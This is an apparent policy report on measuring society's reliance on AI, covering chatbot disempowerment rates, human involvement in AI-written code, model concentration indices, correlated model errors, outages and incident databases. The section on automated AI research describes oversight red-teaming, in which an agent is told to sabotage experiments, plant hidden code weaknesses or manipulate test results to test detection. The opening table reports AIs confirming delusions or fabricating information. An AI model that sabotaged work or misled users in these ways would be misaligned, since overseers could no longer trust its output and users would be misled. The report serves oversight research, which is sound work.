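|---|---|---|---|
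| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms delusions or provides fabricated information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 0.01–0.1% | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | 0.01–0.1% | 0.018% |

A rate of 0.076 percent is about one conversation in 1,300, or 76,000 a day for a chatbot that has 100 million daily conversations. The potential for distortion was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use. In some conversations, users asked for ready-made romantic messages dozens of times and appeared to send them with little or no change.

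The researchers also rated four factors that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, reliance on it, and the user's vulnerability, for example during a mental health crisis. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Disempowerment potential was generally more common where these factors were stronger, though this doesn't show that they caused it.

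AI models classified the conversations, which kept them private but introduced errors. A smaller Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. More than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating. This is a loose test because a severe case rated as moderate would pass. Severe cases are so rare that even a small error rate matters. If the model rated one in 2,000 harmless conversations as severe, those mistakes alone would account for 0.05 percentage points of the 0.076 percent.

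Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never come back to say so. A single transcript also can't show what happened afterwards. The data cover one week and one company's consumers, so they may not apply to other chatbots, and they offer little information about AI's influence inside ministries or firms.

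In a separate set of conversations on which users had submitted feedback, the researchers found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. They are unsure why, but the kinds of users giving feedback may have changed. Users also gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than average. A government that relied on customer satisfaction to detect disempowerment could therefore mistake a worsening problem for an improvement.

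A regulator could turn the study into an indicator by having companies rate a random sample of conversations every quarter. It would need to keep the classifying model and its instructions fixed, or it couldn't tell a change in users from a change in the classifier. Sharma and colleagues have published their instructions, so other companies could use them. The regulator would still need skill tests, because Sharma and colleagues count losing a skill as disempowerment only if people need that skill to understand their situation or act on their values.

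### Human involvement at Google DeepMind

AI companies are among the places where human influence matters most, because their staff use AI to build the next AI systems. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that the AI-generated share of Google's new code rose from 25 percent in October 2024 to 50 percent by autumn 2025 and then to 75 percent. Human developers review this code.

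Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, found that about 88 percent of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). The two figures are compatible, since AI can write a change that a person requested and guided. If both figures cover the same set of changes, AI wrote at least 63 percent of them with a person involved.

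The 88 percent figure is good evidence that Google DeepMind had not automated its software work from start to finish, though about 12 percent of changes went through without this kind of human involvement. But it doesn't measure how much people contributed. An engineer who redesigns half the program and one who tells the AI to try again would both count as involved. The figure also doesn't show whether the people involved would have noticed a serious error, or whether the other 12 percent were spelling corrections or changes to a safety system.

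The figure could also stay the same while people spent much less time on each change. Suppose 100 engineers handle 1,000 changes a week and take part in 880 of them, or about nine each. If AI then produces 10,000 changes a week and the share remains 88 percent, each engineer has to take part in 88, with a tenth of the time for each. A laboratory could reveal this shift by publishing the number of changes and the median time people spent on each.

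A high level of human involvement doesn't rule out faster progress. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found that AI was automating some components of AI research and development while humans remained involved, but found no significant acceleration of the work as a whole. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads the laboratory, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind its growing capabilities. The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI might contribute a great deal in that sense without speeding up the whole process, for example if experiments still have to wait for computing power. But the two statements leave an outsider unsure how much difference AI is making.

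### Measuring the automation of AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that would give a fuller picture. It emphasizes the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it receives. Automation could narrow the gap by giving researchers more time to check results, or widen it by producing more work than they can check.

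Several metrics cover how work is organised, including how researchers spend their time, how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and which actions AI systems may take without human approval. Another metric is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing. A rise could mean that AI is replacing researchers or that chips have become more expensive.

The most useful metric for judging whether human review still matters is probably the one that Chan and colleagues call an oversight effectiveness retrospective. A company looks back at work its AI systems produced, such as code or analyses of experiments, and calculates what proportion turned out to have defects at each level of oversight. Suppose a laboratory does this for 10,000 AI-written code changes, six months after it adopted them:

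| Review before adoption | Changes | Defects found later | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person read all the code | 2,000 | 20 | 1% |
| A person read only the AI's summary | 5,000 | 150 | 3% |
| Automated checks only | 3,000 | 120 | 4% |

All 7,000 changes in the first two rows would count as having human involvement. But reading the summary seems to have helped only slightly, while changes whose code was read had a much lower defect rate. If the laboratory moved 1,000 changes from the first row to the second and the rates stayed the same, it could expect 20 more defects, even though its level of human involvement would not change.

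The comparison is fair only if the changes in each row are similar. Engineers may read the riskiest code most carefully, which would make careful reading look less effective than it is. A laboratory could correct for this by comparing changes of the same kind, or by choosing at random which low-risk changes get a full reading. The comparison would also miss defects nobody had found after six months. The proposal described in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) includes the time it takes to discover defects, by severity, which would help show how serious this omission is.

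Chan and colleagues rate this as the most laborious oversight metric for companies, because staff would have to label outputs and track them over time. For governments, they suggest confidential reporting of other measures, including AI's role in high-stakes decisions and the share of spending that goes to computing. Companies might report these only as industry-wide totals, which would protect trade secrets but could hide one laboratory that had given up most human review.

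Chan and colleagues also propose oversight red-teaming, a counterpart to the seeded-error test. In an isolated copy of its research systems, a company tells an AI agent to sabotage experiments, plant hidden weaknesses in code or manipulate test results, and records what percentage of these actions its oversight detects. The test doesn't show whether an AI system would try any of this without being told to, and the isolated copy may differ from the real systems.

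*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* criticizes such tests for focusing more on automated oversight than on what the people involved understand. A laboratory's software might detect 95 percent of sabotage attempts while none of the laboratory's researchers could explain how its newest training method works. The paper also raises the question of what level of any of these metrics would indicate excessive risk. Anthropic, for example, has reported figures on AI's role in its development work and on its ability to oversee AI agents, but has not proposed a level at which it would limit automation.

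## Measures of how far critical functions rest on a few models

Careful review of an AI system's work protects the agency that does it, but it helps less if hospitals, banks and power companies all use the same model and it goes offline. A flaw in a shared model could also cause the same mistake everywhere. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that failures could spread this way when organisations in critical sectors buy the same AI systems. A government therefore needs to know which models each critical function uses, and how often different models fail together.

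### Tracing functions down to the chips

The first step is to compile a register of critical functions, such as dispatching ambulances or paying pensions. The organisation responsible for each function lists the AI products it uses and asks each vendor which models and computing suppliers those products rely on. A hospital may know only that it bought a scan-reading tool from a local company. That company may rent its model from an AI laboratory, which may rent its computers from a cloud provider.

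The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report from the body that coordinates national financial authorities, describes five layers in the supply of generative AI:

| Layer | What a register would record | How concentrated the Board found it |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Product and vendor | Varies with the use |
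| Pre-trained models | Model, version and developer | Tends towards concentration |
| Training data | Main sources, where known | Companies with the most data find it easiest to get more |
| Computing infrastructure | Cloud provider and data centre | Significantly, among a few global companies |
| Hardware | Maker of the chips | The most concentrated layer |

Failures in these layers spread at different speeds. If a data centre loses power, the products running there may stop within seconds. If a chip maker closes, the chips already in data centres keep working, and the shortage builds up over months or years.

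Products can also share components outside the five layers. In November 2025, an outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT, according to *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a study of office workers who went without language models for four days. An agency that had traced its chatbot to OpenAI's model, and the model to a cloud and its chips, would still have missed Cloudflare. The register also needs updating whenever a vendor changes its model, which can happen without any change to the product's name or appearance.

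### Computing concentration at each layer

The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use when they review mergers:

*HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

Here *s₁* is the first supplier's share in percent, *s₂* is the second's, and so on. A single supplier gives 100² = 10,000, and ten suppliers with equal shares give 1,000.

Suppose five vendors each supply scan-reading software to 20 percent of a country's hospitals. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for vendors, which is the sum of their squared percentage shares, is 5 × 20² = 2,000. But if four of them resell the same model under different names and the fifth uses another, the HHI for models is 80² + 20² = 6,800. If both models run on the same cloud, the HHI for clouds is 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the equivalent number of equal-sized suppliers. Here that is five vendors,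 about one and a half models and one cloud, so a regulator that looked only at vendors would underestimate how concentrated the supply is.

Surveys seldom give every supplier's share, but even partial figures set a minimum for the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares. The Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority asked financial firms to name their top three providers. The Financial Stability Board reports that the three leading model providers made up 44 percent of those named in 2024, up from 18 percent in 2022. If we treat these as market shares, the three add at least 3 × (44/3)², or about 645, to the HHI for models. The top three cloud providers had about three quarters of cloud use, which adds at least 3 × 25² = 1,875 to the HHI for cloud services.

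### Weighting by harm and switching time

Market share is the wrong weight for measuring dependence, because it doesn't show how much harm an interruption would do or how long it would last. A better weight for each function is

*weight = harm per day of interruption × days needed to switch*

The harm is whatever remains after staff have done what they can by hand. To find a model's share, the government adds up the weights of the functions that use it and divides by the total for all functions. An invented example shows how much difference this makes:

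| Function | Model | Share of AI spending | Harm per day (points) | Days to switch | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the grid | P | 15% | 200 | 35 | 7,000 |
| Dispatching ambulances | P | 5% | 100 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Deciding benefit claims | R | 20% | 20 | 49 | 980 |
| Translating tax letters | Q | 60% | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Model Q receives 60 percent of the spending, and the HHI by spending is 60² + 20² + 20² = 4,400. When shares are measured by weight instead, P has 90 percent, Q has almost none, and the HHI is about 8,200. The government should worry most about P, although P receives only a fifth of the money.

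The harm scores are judgements, so officials should check whether the ranking of the models would change if the scores were wrong. In this example, P would stay first even if they halved both of its scores and doubled the others. The formula also treats every day as equally harmful, but a day without pension payments may do little damage while a month may do a great deal. The HHI would not change if every switching time doubled, so the government should also track the total weight.

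Switching time is probably the hardest of these figures to get. The Financial Stability Board lists it among its suggested indicators but found little evidence that authorities study in depth how easily firms could replace one AI service with another. A vendor may promise that customers can change models in an afternoon, but that estimate might cover only the technical connection. The customer would also have to rewrite its instructions for the new model, test it on past cases, get it approved and retrain staff. The best evidence would come from a trial in which an organisation moved a sample of real work to its backup model and timed each step.

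The backup also needs enough capacity. If 40 hospitals share a main supplier and name the same backup, they will all need that backup at once when the main supplier fails. A government can check for this by removing the largest model from the register, moving each function to its named backup, and recomputing the HHI.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Spreading functions across many models protects against outages, but it protects less against errors if the models get the same cases wrong. Failures are correlated when systems fail together more often than they would by chance. If two models each misread 10 scans in 100 and their errors are independent, both misread about 1 scan in 100, so a hospital could catch most errors by having one model check the other. If both misread 8 of the same scans, the second model catches only 2 of the first one's 10 errors.

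*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Pairs drawn from 71 models in one public ranking did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. For pairs drawn from 349 models in another ranking, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent.

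In these rankings, sharing a developer raised agreement by 2 to 7 percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A government that chose the most accurate models for its critical functions would therefore tend to choose models that agree with each other. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A regulator could use the same test to check what vendors enter in a register, because near-identical mistakes suggest that two products share a model.

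Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people taking the test might well choose them too. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined questions that all 37 of its models had failed and found that some of the agreement came from flaws in the test.

Later studies still found strong correlations between models' errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

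Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 67 models from 21 providers the same mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 17 of 330, or 5.2 percent. Estimates based on how often pairs of models failed together had predicted only about 2 percent. Pairs can't reveal the full risk, as three models, A, B and C, can show. Each row of this table describes a quarter of all cases:

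| Cases | Models that fail in country 1 | Models that fail in country 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | None | A, B and C |
| Second quarter | A and B | A |
| Third quarter | A and C | B |
| Last quarter | B and C | C |

In both countries, each model fails in half of cases and any two fail together in a quarter. But the three models never all fail on the same case in country 1, while in country 2 they do in a quarter of cases. A regulator should therefore record how often all the models available for a function fail on the same case. Buying models from different companies may not reduce shared failures much. In a smaller set of 15 models, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder test, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38.

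Correlation can also show how many independent forecasters a group of models is equivalent to. If the errors of *n* equally good forecasts have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of the same model were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. Models from different companies may not be much more independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. At 0.78, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. That probably overstates the problem, since even good forecasters who work separately will err in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

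A state could monitor some of this without help from AI companies. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) used a compression program, the kind of software that makes zip files, to measure how much structure two models' answers share. Answers that share structure shrink more when compressed together than separately. The researchers removed the effects of length and of how often each character appears, then compared 38 models. Models with less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of tests. The average correlation was a modest −0.22, but groups of five models chosen for having less structure in common gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups. Tieman and Markou have not yet tried the method on agents.

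### Algorithmic monoculture

The use of one algorithm by many decision-makers is called algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop. The usual fear is that one shock will make them all fail at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can make decisions worse even without a shock, and even when the algorithm is better than the people it replaces.

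In their model, two firms each hire one person, one after the other. Suppose one of three applicants is outstanding. A human recruiter ranks her first 60 percent of the time, second 20 percent and last 20 percent. An algorithm does better, with 65, 20 and 15 percent. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, so one of them hires her 85 percent of the time. If each firm uses its own recruiter, the first hires her 60 percent of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter independently judges the two remaining applicants and picks her 70 percent of the time. The chance that one of the firms hires her is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88 percent. Yet each firm does slightly better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, so neither has a reason to stop using it.

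Raghavan has since co-written a partial defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan accept that a variety of algorithms brings in more information, but suggest that one algorithm combining them all could do as well, if anyone could build it. They reject the objection that monoculture shuts more people out, because if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without however many algorithms the firms use. Discrimination may also be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in several that interact. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates how much a hiring market can lose in total, likewise finds no sign of a grave risk to overall welfare.

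The argument about jobs doesn't apply to many public services. Sickness benefit has no fixed number of places, so wrongly rejecting one person doesn't free a place for another. If offices share a model, a second office will probably reject the same person too. A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues gives an idea of how often people could be rejected everywhere. Each of 20 firms interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model rated highest, and about 20 percent of applicants got no interview. If each firm had chosen its quarter at random, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. Some of the 20 percent were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

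### What outages reveal

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Pacific Time, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations. OpenAI reported a routing error that began at about 7:43, which it fixed about 34 minutes later, and then a second disturbance. Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem that ended by 9:16. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to the "compute partners" it affected. Some Grok services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reported more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from the United States alone.

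Single outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three services to fail at once. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* did not determine whether the cause was coincidence or a hidden shared dependency. A government with a complete register could have checked that morning whether any of the services shared the Memphis centre.

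Outage logs can also point to shared components that nobody has registered. If each of three services is down 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, all three should be down together for about one hour in 114 years. More frequent overlaps would suggest a common cause, though they might also occur because customers of the first service to fail switch to the others and overload them.

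Complaints show that people noticed an outage, but not which activities it disrupted. To measure the effect on one activity, *AIDA* (2026) matched a registry of 709 disruptions at 17 AI vendors with the activity of automated trading programs on Ethereum, a blockchain whose records are public. During OpenAI outages, traders released new programs at 68 percent of the normal rate (margin of error 48 to 94 percent). Across all vendors' outages, programs already in use kept trading at 99 percent of the normal rate. Releases rebounded on the third day after a disruption began, but the total over the whole period was about 15 percent lower than expected.

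These traders apparently needed AI to write their software but not to run it. A short outage would do them little harm, but a long one would leave them with programs they couldn't easily update. A hospital that relies on AI to read every scan would have problems within an hour. The register should therefore record whether a function uses AI while it operates or only to build and maintain its tools.

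### What financial regulators already collect

Finance has the closest equivalent to such a register. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), financial firms keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), three EU supervisory bodies collected this data and used it to publish a list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports that they considered how important each supplier was to the financial system, how easily firms could replace it, and how concentrated its services were.

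The 19 suppliers on the list are now subject to direct EU oversight. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes them as cloud, data centre and network companies and makers of specialised financial technology. None of these categories covers companies whose main business is developing AI models, although some of the cloud companies also sell access to models.

Britain has a similar regime for "critical third parties". The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* names the first four as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, with oversight starting on 13 July 2026. These companies must submit a self-assessment every year, and the Treasury expects to designate more over time, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third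 Parties* reports that in January Parliament's Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

The British oversight applies only to services for the financial sector, as Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* points out. If a cloud provider under this oversight also ran ambulance dispatch software, financial regulators would have no authority over that service. A national register would have to cover every critical sector to show that a bank and an ambulance service could fail together.

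Contract registers can also miss AI models. The Financial Stability Board notes that firms often use pre-trained models without a formal contract, for example by downloading an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. A bank that runs such a model on its own computers depends less on any one supplier, but it still shares the model's errors with its other users.

The Board's survey, which drew 28 responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation, found several other gaps:

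- Authorities define AI differently. Firms also disagree on whether a bought model that they have modified is "third-party" or "internally developed".
- Fewer than half of the authorities collect data every year, and none do so more often.
- Few ask which AI applications are critical, and those that do tend to rely on the firms' own judgement.
- Broader reports on suppliers and operational incidents often don't show which problems involved AI.
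- Few authorities have data on whether AI leads financial firms to make the same trades at the same time.
- Many AI suppliers are outside the legal reach of financial supervisors.

Some of the Board's proposed indicators would fill these gaps. Authorities could count how many critical services depend on one supplier or a group of connected ones, and how many firms use each popular model. They could also calculate what share of the sector's assets belongs to firms whose critical operations use third-party AI. This share is a rough way to weight by harm, because a large bank counts for more than a small one. There may still be time to collect a baseline in finance, since firms in the 2024 British survey rated only about 16 percent of their third-party AI applications as highly important to their business.

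### Whether a few strong suppliers are safer

A high HHI is not necessarily bad. A large cloud provider can afford security teams and spare data centres that a small vendor can't, and the Financial Stability Board lists better cyber and operational resilience among the benefits of well-resourced suppliers. It adds that a firm with too many suppliers may struggle to manage them. Breaking up a concentrated market could replace the risk of one large failure with the risk of many smaller ones that do more damage in total.

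If 100 hospitals all used one excellent supplier whose service was down for 2 hours a year, they would lose 200 hospital-hours of service a year. If each used a different small supplier that was down for 10 hours a year, they would lose 1,000. But the single supplier's outages would hit all 100 hospitals at once, when no neighbouring hospital could take patients, while the small suppliers' outages would rarely coincide. The single supplier would do more harm overall only if each doubling in the number of hospitals offline multiplied the harm per hour by more than about 2.5.

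To settle the question for a real service, a government would need to know how many hours of outage and how many security breaches customers of large and small suppliers suffer, and how often different suppliers' outages overlap. Suppliers' status pages and incident reports could provide this. The government would also need to know how much worse the harm gets as more functions stop together, which joint drills across several hospitals or agencies could roughly estimate. Shared errors need a separate comparison, since a very secure model can still be wrong. The government would compare the harm from one accurate model's mistakes with the harm from several less accurate models that fail on different cases.

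The risk of rare disasters will remain hard to judge from these measures. A supplier that has gone ten years without a major failure could still have a failure rate as high as one every three years or so, because about one in 20 suppliers with that rate would go ten years without a failure by luck.

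## Incident databases and the trends they report

Incident databases collect cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The two best known show steep increases, but both take most of their cases from the news. Their totals therefore also rise when people use AI more or journalists write about it more, so the increases don't necessarily mean that people are losing control of AI.

### How the databases find their cases

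Sean McGregor began work in 2018 on what became the AI Incident Database. McGregor (2026) writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the model was aviation, which became safe partly by studying every accident. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors decide whether AI was involved enough for it to count. They give each incident a number and attach the reports about it. According to Stanford HAI, this process produces better records than automatic collection, but it is slow and favours English-language media and highly visible cases.

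The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects its cases automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes these steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor takes the events that involve AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
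3. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles about an "incident" describe only a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm, using articles from three different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten most similar summaries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

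The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gathers articles for up to four days after an event, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to enter as a separate event. Duplicates can also appear on a single day. One record dated 1 December 2026 describes an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks. Another record with the same date combines what seems to be the same attack with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network in Britain. A government that added up these records would count the Canadian attack twice and treat a simulation as harm.

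An incident total also counts each incident once, however much harm it involved. One incident in the AI Incident Database is about software that skipped or misread graduates' names at an Arizona college. Another, on the database's home page in November 2026, is about a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is meant to correct for this. It uses a language model to rate the severity of each case in the AI Incident Database for ten types of harm. Because it takes its cases from that database, it is not a third independent list and lacks any incident missing from the database.

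Severity is hard to rate consistently. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two experts rated the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Several language models agreed with the experts' final joint ratings at least that well, but 0.31 is a low standard. The ratings can probably distinguish a misread name from a death, but a small year-to-year change in average severity would mean little.

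### What the counts show

When Stanford HAI published its 2026 report, the AI Incident Database listed 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 55 percent. The yearly figure had stayed below 100 before 2022. The OECD monitor averaged 326 incidents a month over six months and recorded 435 in January 2026, its highest monthly figure and more than the AI Incident Database listed for all of 2025. The OECD counts are higher mainly because the monitor searches news in many languages and needs no editor to approve each case.

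A survey of business leaders by Stanford HAI and McKinsey gives a different picture. In both 2024 and 2025, 8 percent said their organisations had had AI incidents. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30 to 50 percent, while the share with only one or two fell from 42 to 29 percent. Incidents therefore seem to have become more frequent where they already occurred, without spreading to a larger share of organisations. Because the number of organisations asked is known, the survey can show what share had incidents, but it left out China and relied on companies to notice and admit their incidents.

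The kinds of incident matter as much as the total. TIME reports that cases of malicious use in the AI Incident Database, especially scams and disinformation, have risen eightfold since 2022. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation combined. These trends are a poor measure of dependence, because a country can have thousands of deepfake scams without relying on AI for anything important, or have none even though its ambulance service could not operate without AI.

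### Three reasons a count can rise

The number of incidents in a database is the product of three things:

*count = use × harm rate × chance of being reported*

Use is the amount of activity involving AI, such as the number of decisions it makes or the distance it drives. The harm rate is the number of incidents per unit of use, and the chance of being reported is the share of those incidents that reach the database. A government mostly wants to know the harm rate, but the databases give only the number of reported incidents.

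Suppose the incident count rises by 55 percent, as it did between 2024 and 2025, while use of AI rises by 60 percent. If the chance of an incident being reported stays the same, total harm rises, but harm per use falls by about 3 percent (1.55 / 1.60 = 0.97).

The answer depends heavily on reporting, which nobody measures:

| Change in the chance of being reported | Change in harm per use |
|---|---|
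| Falls by 20% | Rises by 21% |
| No change | Falls by 3% |
| Rises by 20% | Falls by 19% |

The chance that an incident is recorded may rise when a famous case makes journalists look for similar ones, or when a database hires another editor. It may fall when a kind of harm becomes too common to be news. For example, in May 2026 the OECD monitor included the case of a woman in Venice whom a local clinic was treating for addiction to a chatbot. It was the first such case reported in Italy, and if many more follow, the later ones are unlikely to make the news.

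A government could estimate the chance that an incident reaches a public database by checking a sample of organisations directly. If inspectors went through the records of 30 hospitals and found 50 incidents involving AI, two of which were in a public database, the chance for hospitals would be about 4 percent. An estimate based on two matches would be rough, but repeating the exercise every year with a larger sample would show whether reporting was changing.

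An incident rate also has to compare each type of harm with the type of AI use that could cause it. Dividing all incidents by all AI use would mix deepfake scams with robotaxi crashes, and a surge in harmless chatbot conversations would make the overall rate fall even if the cars became more dangerous. For robotaxis, the natural denominator is distance driven. The monitor's record of a US investigation into Avride, which runs robotaxis with Uber, mentions 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, but a count of database entries would include them as one incident. A regulator that knew how far Avride's cars had driven could calculate a crash rate.

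### Why news is a poor denominator

The OECD divides its count of incidents by the amount of AI news. Its researchers reported in January 2026 that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of all AI-related events their system detected. By May, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* reported that the share had fallen.

This ratio does correct for growth in news coverage of AI. If newspapers double their coverage of everything to do with AI, reported incidents and the total both double, and the share stays the same. A stable share is therefore a reason to doubt that the rising count shows AI becoming more harmful.

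But AI news can grow faster or slower than AI use. Suppose a monitor finds 300 incidents among 30,000 AI news events one month, a share of 1 percent. A year later, the press is also covering AI companies' share prices and disputes over data centres, and the monitor finds 600 incidents among 90,000 events. The share has fallen by a third, to 0.67 percent. Yet if AI use had grown by only 50 percent, reported incidents per use would have risen by a third. The share could also rise in a quiet month for the AI industry, even if AI had become no more dangerous.

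The OECD's count of hazards comes even closer to measuring what people are talking about. The hazards dated 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's forecast that AI could make asset prices collapse, and Nvidia and SpaceX's plan to put an AI data centre into orbit. The count rises when experts give more warnings or companies announce more ambitious products. In May the OECD described the monitor as covering incidents and hazards "from public sources". By December it had changed the label to "media discourse monitor", which is a better description.

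The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also uses the data to study which risks the media cover. It sorts the reports into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. It finds that some themes take up a growing share of coverage, some a shrinking share, and others come and go.

Because these are shares, a theme's share can fall while its number of incidents rises. If privacy accounts for 50 of 200 reports one year and 80 of 500 the next, its share falls from 25 to 16 percent, although there are 30 more privacy reports. A ministry that moved staff away from privacy because its share fell would be making a mistake. The themes are more useful for seeing which problems the public is hearing about and which have dropped out of the news and may need checking by other means.

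### When incidents happen and when editors add them

An incident can enter a database years after it happened. The AI Incident Database added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, but many had happened earlier (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Atherton, an editor at the database, had been searching news and fact-checking sites in Southeastern Europe for cases it had missed. These included a manipulated video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić from 2023 and several fake medical advertisements in Bulgaria from 2024.

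A plot of these cases by the date they entered the database would show a wave of Balkan deepfakes in spring 2026 because an editor had started looking for them.

The database gained another 148 incidents between May and July, 36 percent more than in the previous three months. Atherton (2026) warns in the following *AI Incident Roundup* that this batch does not show how often harms occurred. The batch includes many incidents from Kosovo because fake election videos there led Atherton to search back through the local press. Only 41 of the first 122 incidents in the batch are dated May to July.

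Counting incidents by the date they happened avoids false waves, but the totals for past years then keep changing as editors learn of older incidents. Of the incidents they added between May and July, at least 37 happened in 2025 and at least four in 2024. Adding these to the figures Stanford HAI published would raise the increase between 2024 and 2025 from 55 to 68 percent.

The count for the most recent year is usually too low because editors have had less time to find its incidents. It is fairer to compare counts taken the same length of time after each year ends. Suppose a database listed 200 incidents for 2024 by April 2025, and by April 2026 it listed 260 for 2024 and 300 for 2025. Comparing 300 with 260 gives growth of 15 percent, while comparing 300 with 200, the number known after the same four months, gives 50 percent. A statistical office needs old copies of the data to make the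 second comparison. The AI Incident Database lets anyone download all of its records, so an office could save a copy every quarter. This would still not correct for editors searching harder in one year than in another.

The OECD monitor's figures have a different break, in November 2024, when it switched from older machine-learning methods to language models. It is still reclassifying its earlier cases with the new method, and until it finishes, some of the change between 2024 and 2025 may come from the switch. The monitor's total, including hazards, grew from about 14,783 in May 2026 to about 19,533 at the start of December, or roughly 23 a day, but some of those additions may be older events.

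### Estimating what both lists miss

Biologists who want to know how many fish are in a lake catch some, mark them and release them. Later they catch more and see how many have marks. The same calculation can estimate how many incidents are missing from two lists:

*N = n₁ × n₂ / m*

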